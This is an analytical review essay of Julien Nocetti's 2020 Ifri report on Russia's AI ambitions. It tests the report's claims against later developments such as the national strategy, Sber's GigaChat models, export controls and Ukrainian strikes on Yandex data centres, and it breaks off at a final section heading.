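# Julien Nocetti's "The Outsider: Russia in the Race for Artificial Intelligence" and how its judgement has held up

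## What the report is and what it argues

Julien Nocetti's *The Outsider* is a study of Russia's attempt to become a power in artificial intelligence (AI). The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris, published it in December 2020 in Russie.Nei.Reports, its series on Russia and the countries around it. Nocetti calls Russia an "outsider" compared with the United States and China. He thinks weak investment, imported technology and emigration hold the country back, but he expects the state to sustain some specialities because it has uses for them abroad, at home and in the armed forces.

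Nocetti holds a doctorate in political science and was a research fellow at Ifri from 2009 to September 2019. In 2020 he was an associate fellow there, a lecturer at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy and the head of a chair in cyber-risk governance at Rennes School of Business. He studied the Russian internet before turning to AI. He published an article on the web and Russian politics in 2012, another on Moscow's plans for a "sovereign internet" in 2019, and an Ifri study on AI in international politics generally in November 2019. The paper's French edition lists a book on the geopolitics of digital technology as due in 2021.

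The French edition, *Un outsider paradoxal* (2020), also has the better title. It means "a paradoxical outsider", and the English version drops the adjective even though most of Nocetti's argument is about the paradox. He describes a Russia that has good mathematicians but a poor electronics industry, is both bombastic and cautious, and is gaining diplomatic weight as its economic power declines. The translation also makes a chapter heading stronger by changing the description of Russian AI from "surtout militarisée" (mostly militarised) to "a Militarized AI".

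According to its imprint, the English edition received support from the Directorate General for International Relations and Strategy (DGRIS), part of the French defence ministry, which has its own interest in the subject. Still, the study is hardly a threat assessment, since the chapter on people, data and chips is longer than the one on weapons and disinformation.

### Putin's remark of 2017

Like much Western writing on Russian AI, Nocetti's report starts with a remark by President Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin told students in a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

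Fuller reports of Putin's remarks are milder than the slogan. According to the news site GantNews, he also spoke of threats that are hard to foresee, said that no single "pair of hands" should gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia, if it led, would share AI as it shares nuclear technology. David Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, objected within days to outlets that had reported the remarks as a Russian plan to take over the world. Meyer also noted Putin's prediction that drones would decide future wars, which got less attention at the time.

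The line on AI does not appear in Putin's opening remarks, which are recorded in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin told the students, and an online audience that the Kremlin expected to exceed a million schoolchildren, that some countries had far more people than Russia and that others had much more effective technology and administration. He said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He listed promising fields for a career, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but did not mention AI.

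Nocetti interprets Putin's remark in two ways. In his chapter on Russian debates, he suggests that it may be a call to catch up: Russia's leaders know that the country does not drive innovation, and a rousing prophecy conveys urgency. Samuel Bendett (2018) had reached much the same view in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, and the opening remarks fit it well. In the chapter on China, Nocetti is more definite, writing that Putin's statements "were designed to position Russia in relation to China". China's leaders had unveiled their own plan two months earlier, worth $148 billion by his figure, to lead the world in AI by 2030. He cites no source for Putin's intention and relies only on the timing. Putin could have meant both, but the evidence for a call to catch up is much stronger.

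### How the argument runs

Nocetti begins with two conflicting Russian aims. Russia wants the gains of interdependence, meaning foreign components, research partners and money, but it also wants technological sovereignty, the ability to run its technology without suppliers who could cut it off. Each of those gains makes it depend on another such supplier. Nocetti sees the same tension in the European Union. American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sharpened the tension for Russia by showing Moscow what losing a supplier means.

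Five weaknesses then limit how far Russia can get on either front.

- **Investment.** Russia spends half as large a share of its economy on research and development as France does, and a quarter of the share that Israel and South Korea spend.
- **Isolation from scientific and standards networks.** Russia ranks 14th in the world for patents, and Nocetti considers it irrelevant in the bodies that set technical standards.
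- **Political pressure on private firms.** Companies such as the social network VK grew up without state interference, until their strategic value attracted the authorities, who then forced them to collaborate.
- **Foreign supply chains**, above all for chips.
- **Brain drain**, the emigration of highly trained people.

These problems make one another worse. Nocetti notes, for example, that state financing of AI often means low salaries, which gives good developers another reason to leave. He says that solving these problems would take more than money. Russia would also need a great effort across several industries, and a political system that moved away from state direction, a "fortress mentality" and weak intellectual property rights.

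Nocetti also asks whether these weaknesses lead outsiders to underestimate Russia, and his answer depends on what the Kremlin wants AI for. In his view, it has so far cared less about competitive industry or scientific prestige than about the flexibility that Russia's system of rule allows (the French word is "réactivité", closer to quickness of response). A government that wants cameras to recognise faces in its capital, or a cheap way to unsettle an opponent, needs only a few competent teams and the power to direct them, not the world's best AI industry. He therefore predicts that Moscow will preserve "niches of expertise" for foreign policy and domestic control. The same priorities explain why it leaves a large share of the work to the armed forces and the defence industry.

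It is less clear how much of Russian AI the defence sector controls. Nocetti writes in his introduction that the sector continues to monopolise both basic research and applications for the market. In his chapter on civilian policy, however, he puts Sberbank, the majority state-owned bank that drafted the 2019 national AI strategy, at the centre of commercial development. The abstract's claim that the armed forces are in charge of "big parts" of AI is easier to defend.

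Nocetti's respect for Russian skill draws on the history of Soviet research. In 1954 the mathematician Alexey Lyapunov ran a seminar in Moscow on automata and thought that brought together mathematicians, neurologists, linguists and psychologists. From the 1960s to 1990 the central figure was Dmitry Pospelov, whose work led to more than 300 expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to jobs such as diagnosis and maintenance. Soviet researchers had their own programming language, REFAL, and an association of about 300 members. The field declined in the 1990s, when the new authorities had other priorities. The teaching of mathematics and programming survived, with some setbacks, and the 2019 strategy relies on it.

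Calling Russia an "outsider" is a fairly modest claim. In French sporting usage, an outsider is a runner whom few people back but who may still place, and Nocetti applies the word to Russia's standing against two particular rivals. He does not mean that Russia is out of the race, isolated or harmless, and he does not systematically compare it with Britain, Israel or France. The goal in the 2019 strategy is to become "one of the world leaders"; Nocetti suggests that the realistic goal may be a place among the top five AI powers, with technological sovereignty intact. His source for the top five is a Kommersant FM item from June 2019, four months before Putin signed the strategy, so it is at best a guide to the mood in Moscow, not to official policy.

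### What the evidence can bear

Nocetti builds his study around official texts: the 2019 decree, Putin's speeches and the defence ministry's plans. These are good evidence of what the government wanted, or wanted others to think it wanted, but poor evidence of what it spent. Nocetti writes that the decree raised the AI budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion without saying who would receive the money or how much of it was military. A few months after his study appeared, the *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), from the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, put actual state spending for 2018 to 2020 at 8.7 billion roubles, roughly $118 million. The $6.1 billion was a six-year budget, and much of it may have been planned for later years, but the gap between announced and actual spending is still very wide.

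To report events, Nocetti relies on the Russian press, mainly newspapers such as *Kommersant* and *Vedomosti*. These are good sources on appointments, acquisitions and joint ventures. On weapons, the papers largely repeat what the ministry and the manufacturers tell them, and Nocetti warns that officials like to display capabilities they have not proved effective. Some of the sourcing is thin. He quotes Putin as warning that a country without time to develop AI may be destroyed, but his footnote cites a magazine interview with Olga Uskova, president of the Russian company Cognitive Technologies.

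In 2019 Russia ranked 46th of 129 countries in the Global Innovation Index, 43rd of 141 in the Global Competitiveness Index and 29th of 194 in the AI Readiness Index. Only the last is about AI, and such rankings leave out military programmes, where Nocetti thinks much of the Russian effort goes. Rankings can also support opposite conclusions. Nocetti points out that Moscow State University fell in the computer science rankings from 43rd in 2017 to between 101st and 125th in 2020. Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko, writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center in August 2020, used the 2019 computer science rankings, which included sixteen Russian universities, two of them in the top hundred, and concluded that Russia was doing quite well.

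The interviews are the most interesting material and the hardest to check. Nocetti held about ten between December 2019 and May 2020, all anonymous, with political scientists, journalists, a military analyst, an industry representative and a few others. He describes none of them as a government official. Interviewees expressed doubts about the army's new research campus and worries that Chinese companies were absorbing Russian talent, concerns that official texts omit. The interviews establish that some informed people held these concerns, but there are too few to establish how many others shared them.

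### Other judgements of the time

Nobody serious in these years thought Russia was about to overtake the United States or China, but analysts disagreed about whether a state could improve its country's position in AI by decree, and about where any success would come.

Aaron Bateman, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, was the most pessimistic, in *Russia's Quest to Lead the World in AI Is Doomed* (Defense One, 2019). He argued that corruption, insecure property rights and the security services would make the effort fail, as they had with Skolkovo, the technology park outside Moscow that the government founded in 2010 as a Russian Silicon Valley. He expected secrecy to cut researchers off from Western colleagues and drive the best of them abroad.

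Five months later, in Defense One's *Russia's AI Quest is State-Driven* (2019), Bendett was more open to the state-led model. He pointed out that the Pentagon had funded the research behind the internet and mobile phones, and that the Soviet Union had led the space race for a decade. But he also had doubts about slow bureaucracies, brain drain and the theft that huge state budgets tend to attract. His article also reveals a weakness in the comparison with the Pentagon, since there was a large private market for American research, whereas Skolkovo's developers found the Russian market too small and took their work abroad. Nocetti is closer to Bateman, since he counts state direction among the things that would have to change.

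Markotkin and Chernenko agreed with Nocetti about how far Russia could get in AI. They thought it had "no chance of catching up" even if AI became its highest priority, but that under favourable conditions it could become a local leader in certain areas. They disagreed with him about who would lead the work. Nocetti gives the leading role to the defence ministry, while they expected large technology companies to be the driving force, for example in driverless vehicles, though they granted that the military sector was among the strongest. This disagreement is more useful than the argument over whether the quest was doomed.

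The NTI centre's almanac is valuable because it comes from a centre that, by Nocetti's account, the Russian authorities funded and liked to show off. Yet the centre's analysts ranked Russia 23rd in the world for AI conference papers and called 2020 "almost disastrous" for venture capital, with $84 million invested. They estimated that China's government spent 35 times as much on AI as Russia's did, relative to the size of each economy. Their editor-in-chief complained that almost all of the previous year's recommendations still stood. The centre was asking for three to five times more research money, so it had a motive to stress the lag. It also illustrated Nocetti's paradox by ranking Russian specialists first in the world for AI skills while reporting a standing shortage of about 5,000 data scientists.

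Eleonore Pauwels of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, made an earlier argument similar to Nocetti's about niches. Quoted in Dougherty and Jay's *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she judged that Russia lacked the means to compete with the two leaders but could use the knowledge it had to cause trouble abroad, because "creating chaos is cheap".

### Claims that later events can test

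Nocetti wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and before chatbots made large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text, the centre of the AI race. His report considers neither development, but four of its claims are specific enough to check against what followed.

1. **The weaknesses persist** unless Russia changes its political system as well as its spending. Plentiful private capital, advanced chips made at home or a return of emigrants, without such a change, would count against him.
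2. **The niches survive.** This is the easiest claim to satisfy, since Nocetti does not say how many niches there will be or how good Russia must be in them. A fair test asks whether the Russian state can do something with AI that matters to other countries or to its own citizens.
3. **Dependence on China grows.** Nocetti writes that it "will only grow in the decades to come", without qualification.
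4. **Isolation stays "only relative".** In 2020 this rested on partnerships with American companies as well as Chinese ones, so half of it could fail while the other half held.

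## The national strategy, Sberbank and Yandex

Putin signed the national AI strategy in October 2019. By then, Nocetti writes, people had speculated for two years about why the authorities were so slow, and he counts Russia as only the 30th country to adopt such a strategy. It runs to 2030, with a progress report due in 2024. The strategy defines AI as technologies that imitate human thinking, including the ability to learn and to find solutions without a ready-made algorithm, and that do specific tasks about as well as people or better.

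The strategy's priorities are civilian. They cover industry and services as well as healthcare, education and public services, with better scientific training to support them all. The strategy does not mention defence, which Nocetti calls an important omission. He thinks military needs "lurk behind every recommendation", from public-private partnerships to the training of specialists. That is a reasonable inference, since someone who learns computer vision on X-rays can later apply it to drones. But the omission itself is weak evidence, because governments seldom discuss weapons in documents about civilian policy.

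The most specific proposals concern data. Developers are to get speech, medical, weather, industrial and surveillance data from new or updated Russian databases. Nocetti takes "priority access to public platforms" to mean access for the authorities, and he contrasts this with the United States, where the federal government opens its own data to developers. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since the Russian databases are also meant for developers.

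### Who pays

Nocetti gives no period for the $6.1 billion AI budget. Spread evenly, it comes to about $0.55 billion a year over the eleven years from 2019 to 2030, or about $1 billion a year over six years, which is the more likely period. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year, eighty times the higher figure. No plausible adjustment closes a gap of that size, though the comparison is a little unfair to Russia because Microsoft builds for customers all over the world and Sberbank also spends its own money on AI.

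Nocetti sees the source of funding as the more serious problem. In 2018 the federal budget paid for 67% of Russian research and development, so private sources paid for at most 33%, compared with 77% in the United States and 79% in China. He concludes that the strategy gives private companies a secondary role, as Soviet planning did. His figures cover all research, so they reflect the general conditions in which Russian AI developed more than the funding of AI itself.

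Russia's spending on research and development has remained low. It was about 0.94% of economic output in 2023, against 2.6% in China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) writes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that the Russian share has barely changed since 2010. He recalls that Sberbank invited Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, to a panel in 2016. Graham told his hosts that Russia had always been good at inventing things and bad at selling them, and that they wanted "the milk without the cow". The cow stood for secure property, political competition and independent courts.

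### Sberbank and the Kremlin

Nocetti expected Sberbank, which had drafted the strategy, to become the commercial "center of AI development" in Russia. The state owned 52% of it, and its chief executive, German Gref, was already calling it an AI company instead of a retail bank.

Nocetti is more tentative about why the two sides wanted this arrangement. Sberbank, facing a stagnant economy, "may wish" to use its enormous store of data to enter new businesses. The Kremlin "may be seeking" information about voters. He also reports that "certain observers" suspect the state wanted a monopoly on a new strategic resource. All of this is speculation, and the part about voters rests largely on one commentary by Konstantin Gaaze for the Carnegie Moscow Center in August 2019. Yet two sentences later Nocetti writes, without qualification, that the Kremlin will be able to target voters much more precisely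 than Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He offers no evidence of such a system, and a government that decides who may stand for election has less need of one.

Nocetti's account of the commercial motive has held up better. Sberbank, now known as Sber, did diversify, and its GigaChat models are the main product of the state-led effort.

Nocetti's judgement has held up better on facial recognition, his chief example of AI in domestic control and the sort of niche he had in mind. By January 2020 Moscow had a network of 175,000 cameras with software from the Russian company NtechLab, and the authorities planned to put similar cameras in schools, linked to a system called "Orwell". In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man political protest on the Moscow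 metro in 2019. The court concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify and find him.

### The company Nocetti left out

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, appears twice in Nocetti's study, once in a list of Russian platforms and once in a footnote as a rival to Sberbank's cloud business. This brief treatment is the largest gap in his account of civilian AI. Yandex's search engine, maps, taxi service and voice assistant, Alice, had given it years of data on how Russians write, speak and move. Nocetti argues that Russia produces little data for AI, and Yandex was the obvious case for testing that claim.

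Yandex was also the best evidence for Nocetti's argument about political pressure. In November 2019, a year before he published, parliament was considering a bill to limit foreign ownership of important internet companies, and Yandex set up a foundation that could veto large share purchases and transfers of its key technology. Sberbank gave the foundation the special veto share it had held in Yandex since 2009.

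The invasion of Ukraine then split the company. In July 2024 its Dutch parent completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for about 475 billion roubles, roughly $5 billion. The price included the steep discount the Russian government demanded from departing foreign owners. The parent became Nebius Group, led by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation would want Russian agencies accessing its data.

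Other owners fared worse. Gateway House, a think tank in Mumbai, reports that Oleg Tinkov, the founder of the digital bank now called T-Bank, criticised the invasion and then, by his own account, had to sell his 35% stake without negotiating the price. Nocetti lists "political pressure on private companies" as a weakness and, if anything, seems to have understated it. However, Markotkin and Chernenko were more accurate about who would do the work when, in 2020, they expected large technology companies to lead. The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, give two Russian examples of a large general-purpose model, from Sber and Yandex.

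### How good are the models?

Sber launched its current flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* that anyone can use it free through Sber's assistant and that developers can download it. Sber says the model writes and checks code more reliably than its predecessor.

Sber's own tests should be read with caution. Its table for the previous version, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, compares the model with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B, the latter with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Both date from the spring of 2025, about a year before GigaChat 3.1 Ultra reached a public leaderboard in March 2026. The table includes no American models.

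That leaderboard is MERA, a set of tests in Russian run by an industry association that Sber helped to found. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives the model an overall score of 0.712 and 22nd place. Its best result was sixth place, on a test of everyday cause and effect. It came ninth on two tests of what a Russian education teaches: questions from a Russian quiz game and the school-leaving exam. It came 38th on mathematical logic and 70th on questions that require combining several facts. The model might be quite good for help with Russian homework, but these results are much less promising for the long, multi-step assignments that Sber now advertises.

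In March 2026 Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, examined GigaChat as if it were a master's student. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 76.9% of 500 new multiple-choice questions on computer science and got a 4, or "good", for the exam as a whole. Skoltech's professors wrote the questions themselves, so the model could not have memorised them. But passing an exam for human graduates is weak evidence of how close GigaChat is to the best American or Chinese models, which now do far harder things.

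Estimates of that distance vary. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, experts at Moscow's Higher School of Economics admitted in December 2025 that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. This seems too gloomy about the models themselves, because ChatGPT had only just appeared three years earlier, and GigaChat is much better than that version. It makes more sense as an estimate for the whole industry. The lag is also long in some training methods. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* presents online reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and having them scored during training, as the main novelty of the July release, but OpenAI was training models this way in 2022.

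Kiselev dismisses GigaChat as a niche product, made for the domestic market and above all for the state sector. But Nocetti expected the state to settle for niches. They disagree more about whether a niche is worth having than about how far behind Russia is.

### The league tables since 2019

Russia has fallen in international rankings, although the three that Nocetti used are hard to compare over time. In the Global Innovation Index, Russia fell from 46th of 129 countries in 2019 to 59th of 133 in 2024. Small yearly changes in method account for some of the fall, but probably not for all thirteen places. The World Economic Forum has not published its competitiveness ranking since the 2019 edition, in which Russia came 43rd. Oxford Insights redesigned its AI readiness index in 2020, so Russia's 29th place in 2019 cannot be compared directly with its later rankings.

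Newer rankings deal with AI more directly. The Atlantic Council cites a Stanford ranking for 2024 that puts Russia 28th of 36 countries, and the Jamestown Foundation cites a Tortoise Media ranking from the same year that puts it 31st of 83. The second sounds better only because Tortoise counted more countries. Both are far below the top five, which Nocetti had suggested as a realistic goal for Russia.

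The most informative figures are from the innovation index, where Russia ranks 28th for human capital and research but 62nd for knowledge and technology output. Graham's remark about the milk and the cow fits this gap well.

### Targets and a law

Putin revised the strategy in February 2024 and gave it numerical targets for 2030. Universities are to produce at least 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022. The share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55% to 80%. Companies are to sell at least 60 billion roubles' worth of AI development services a year, up from 12 billion.

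The sales target is within reach, mainly because it is low. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, a write-up of Kiselev's essay under the same headline, puts the Russian market for AI software at 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025. The two measures are not identical, but if they are close, the market doubled in three years and could grow somewhat more slowly and still reach the target of 60 billion by 2030. At the same exchange rate, the target is about $760 million for the whole country.

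The next step was a law. Parliament passed Russia's first federal AI law in July 2026, Putin signed it on 26 July, and most of it came into force on 1 September. Early drafts covered the entire AI market, as the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes, but the final text deals with large general-purpose models of at least a billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Two categories of Russian model can qualify for state support:

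- **Sovereign models** must be entirely the work of a Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce them in full.
- **National models** may include foreign components, provided these carry an open licence.

Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". From March 2027 the government can decide where only such models may be used, starting with state information systems, though many existing systems have until September 2032 to switch. Thotahewage and Tarasenko stress that the law does not ban foreign models. Goncharuk (2026) reports in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* that, under the law, training a Russian model on publicly available material will not count as a breach of copyright.

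The official case for all this is stronger than Western commentary tends to allow. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP stopped deliveries and support after February 2022, which hurt ordinary Russian companies as well as the state. That experience is a good reason to keep foreign models out of tax offices and hospitals. In November 2026 Putin said, according to a headline carried with Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026), that Russia must not end up in a position where others cut it off from AI technology. In Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026), Mikhail Mishustin also credits Russian systems with a better grasp of their users' language and culture, and the MERA results give this claim some support.

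None of this explains the values check, which does nothing to secure supply. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, quoted in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), spoke of giving Russian AI "its own color". Alexander Shoitov, a deputy digital minister, was blunter in April, when he said he wanted to censor both users' questions and models' answers, according to an Atlantic Council article. The same article cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused outright to answer, so developers were already restricting answers before the law.

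Rosneft, the state oil company, doubted in its comments on the draft that anyone could build a truly sovereign model, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan*, a Ukrainian report based on *The Moscow Times*. Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, is a close ally of Putin, so this was hardly hostile criticism. The national category offers a way out, similar to a loophole in Russia's earlier rules on domestic software. In 2015 the government created a register of domestic software and gave products on it preference in state purchasing. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that the rules did not restrict foreign open-source code, and that when tax breaks made the register more attractive in 2021, companies rearranged their legal structures instead of writing new software. The government took about a decade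 to start closing that loophole. It has deliberately written a similar one into the law for national models because many Russian developers already start from Chinese models.

### Selling sovereignty abroad

Exports were a modest item in the 2019 strategy, which proposed lower barriers for non-military applications. The 2026 law lists promotion abroad among its aims. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, had told Reuters in June that the bank saw customers in poorer states, from Latin America and Africa to Asia and Oceania, whose governments would like a national AI system but lack the money to develop one. He conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs.

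The Atlantic Council asks what such a customer would own. A government that rents a service hosted in Russia swaps one foreign supplier for another, and the new one is subject to Russian surveillance law. A government that receives a copy and runs it at home is in a much stronger position, even if it still needs Russian updates and support. Sber has weakened its hold on customers by publishing GigaChat 3.5 Ultra for download, since a ministry with enough technical skill could run the model without a contract. Such a ministry could also download a better Chinese model. Sber can add close support and a willingness to build in whatever political filters the buyer wants, which will appeal to some governments. The Atlantic Council names no state that has bought the offer so far.

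### A new horizon

On 26 November 2026, at Sber's AI Journey conference in Moscow, Putin proposed updating the national strategy again. Russian outlets differed on whether 2036 was the current end date or a new one. Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) gives 2036 as the end date of the existing strategy and 2030 as that of the 2019 version. Vek's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ и утвердить план действий* (2026) reports a proposal to update the strategy "to 2036", which suggests that 2036 would be the new end date.

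The confusion over 2036 starts with Putin's sentence, which Balakirev (2026) quotes in full in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*. Grammatically, the date refers to the strategy, not to the national action plan that Putin also wants approved, but it could be the end date of either the old strategy or the new one. The strategy he signed in 2019 ran to 2030, so 2036 is most likely the new end date.

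Putin told the conference that Russia must rebuild its management, production, economy and social services around people and autonomous systems working together, which goes well beyond the 2019 strategy. Kommersant also reported that he proposed building data centres through public-private partnerships. He is now asking private companies to help pay for construction, seven years after the strategy gave them a secondary role.

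## Chips, skilled people and dependence on China

Even with private money to build data centres, a country under sanctions has trouble getting chips for them. Nocetti saw this weakness before the sanctions of 2022. He calls Russia "a second-string player" in electronics and cites an estimate that 80% of its information technology was imported by 2016. The Soviet electronics industry mainly supplied defence, space and nuclear customers, and its output collapsed when the Soviet Union did. Russia made 0.44% of the world's chips in 2009, and its share never passed 3% in the 2010s.

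Russia also lagged in computing power. In 2017 its fifty best supercomputers together had less power than any one of the world's top nine. Nocetti mentions a government programme to close a lag of 5 to 10 years, but he cites a *Nature* article about quantum technology, so the figure may not describe supercomputers. His one encouraging example is a supercomputer that Sberbank developed with the American chip company Nvidia. The bank said in 2019 that it was the 29th most powerful in the world.

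Nocetti makes an error in comparing industrial robot use. He gives Russia four robots per 10,000 workers and South Korea 710 per 100,000, which would make South Korea's rate about 18 times Russia's. The South Korean figure should also be per 10,000, which makes its rate nearly 180 times Russia's.

In January 2020 the Russian government approved an electronics strategy to replace imports first, then sell Russian technology abroad and finally achieve technological dominance, all by 2030. Nocetti thought this highly ambitious. He saw some signs of energy, such as a Russian purchase of Syntacore, which designs processors on an open standard. But Russia's problem was mostly with factories, and Syntacore does not own one.

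### How the export controls work

On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send Russia a wide range of electronics, computers and telecoms equipment, and that it would refuse most applications. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others adopted similar rules.

The department extended its licence controls to many foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment, because Russia could otherwise have bought the same chips in Taiwan. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Russia, including with the Russian-designed Baikal and Elbrus processors it had been manufacturing. In August 2022 Washington added a specific licence requirement for exports to Russia and China of Nvidia's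 A100 and H100, then the main chips for training AI. Nvidia said it had no Russian customers by then.

The export controls hurt AI training more than most other uses because it needs so many chips. A smuggler can carry the chips for a batch of drones in a suitcase, but training a large model takes thousands of matching GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), fast connections between them, and spares. Orders of that size are easier to notice, and a buyer without the manufacturer's support has trouble when parts fail. The effect of the controls also grows over time, because machines bought before 2022 still work but fall further behind each year.

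### What Russia trains on

Russia makes no advanced chips, and its training supercomputers date from before the war, Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 (carried by AsiaOne as *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*). The best known are three belonging to Yandex. One of these, Chervonenkis, is the most powerful supercomputer Russia has disclosed and ranked 19th in the world before the invasion, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), first published by T-invariant. By Yandex's published specifications, the three machines have about 3,800 A100s between them, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

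Reuters also wrote that sanctions have "halted" Russian imports of the American chips needed for training, which is probably too strong. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, from trade records, that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers built for AI to Russia between April and August 2024 for about $300 million. That is about $270,000 a server, close to the ordinary price at the time, though Russian middlemen may have added a margin. Each server has room for eight GPUs, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000, more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers have, and of a newer generation. Nobody has shown publicly where the servers went or whether they run as one system. If they are in use, a large part of Russia's AI hardware does not appear in any ranking.

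The Indian shipments may also weaken Meduza's warning that Russia may fall behind Kazakhstan. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips a server, that is up to 2,400 chips, with between four and five times the raw training speed of Yandex's three machines combined. This would put Kazakhstan ahead of Russia's publicly known machines, but perhaps not ahead of the servers from Mumbai, which on paper are faster still.

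Domestic factories cannot fill the gap. Mikron, the leading Russian chipmaker, works at 90 nanometres and above, while Nvidia's A100 is a 7-nanometre chip. Smaller numbers mean finer circuits. Engineers near Moscow have completed a Russian lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon, but it works at 350 nanometres, a level the leading manufacturers reached in the mid-1990s. Such chips are useful in bank cards and some weapons, but not for training a language model. For AI, the 2020 strategy is still in its import-substitution phase.

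At the AI Journey conference on 26 November, Putin said that a lack of electricity, power grids and complex components was becoming a bottleneck "in the technological race", and that overcoming it would take massive new investment. He was probably describing the race worldwide, because in the longer quotation carried by the state broadcaster Vesti he has just mentioned the giant computing centres now under construction. The Belarusian opposition site Charter97, however, presented the remark as an admission about Russia. A week earlier, according to the city news channel Moscow 24, Putin had said that Russia has the electricity for AI, thanks to its oil, gas and coal, but he made no such claim about chips.

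### The strikes of October 2026

Ukraine then attacked Russia's existing computing power. Drones hit Yandex's data centres in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7 October, in Kaluga the next night and in Vladimir on the night of 10 October. These were three of the company's six, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The Sasovo and Vladimir centres stopped working, and Kaluga's lost several modules. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine had been hitting the infrastructure of large Russian businesses for months, but data centres were a new target, as Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*.

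Ukrainian strikes also hit Sber's facilities that month. The damaged sites held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of computing, and the share of AI computing was probably higher. Sasovo alone housed the first and third most powerful supercomputers that Russia has disclosed.

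All three Yandex supercomputers were out of service in mid-October, though outsiders had to infer how badly they were damaged. Four specialists who spoke to T-invariant blamed the cooling system. Yandex draws in outside air, filters it and blows it through the racks, which is cheap in a cold country. In a fire, the fans can carry soot onto the circuit boards. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can bridge the gaps between contacts and short-circuit boards that the flames never reached. Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer, but the specialists doubted that it had finished.

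Estimates of the repair time differ because they concern different equipment. A *Kommersant* source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said replacements could take up to six months to arrive. The specialists thought cleaning the supercomputers could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips years. Ordinary cloud services recovered much faster. By 10 November Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected customer data, and the remaining 3% was permanently lost.

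The strikes also exposed a risk of technological sovereignty that Nocetti had not considered. He describes a law, which he says was passed in 2015, that forces foreign platforms to keep Russians' data in Russia, and he treats the country's own infrastructure as a source of control. Feoktistov (2026), in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, argues that "sovereign internet" rules left Russian companies more exposed to the attacks. Keeping servers in Russia protects them from foreign courts but puts them within range of Ukrainian drones. Putin has since signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Neither Sber nor Yandex has announced that it will do so.

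### Wishes, departures and losses

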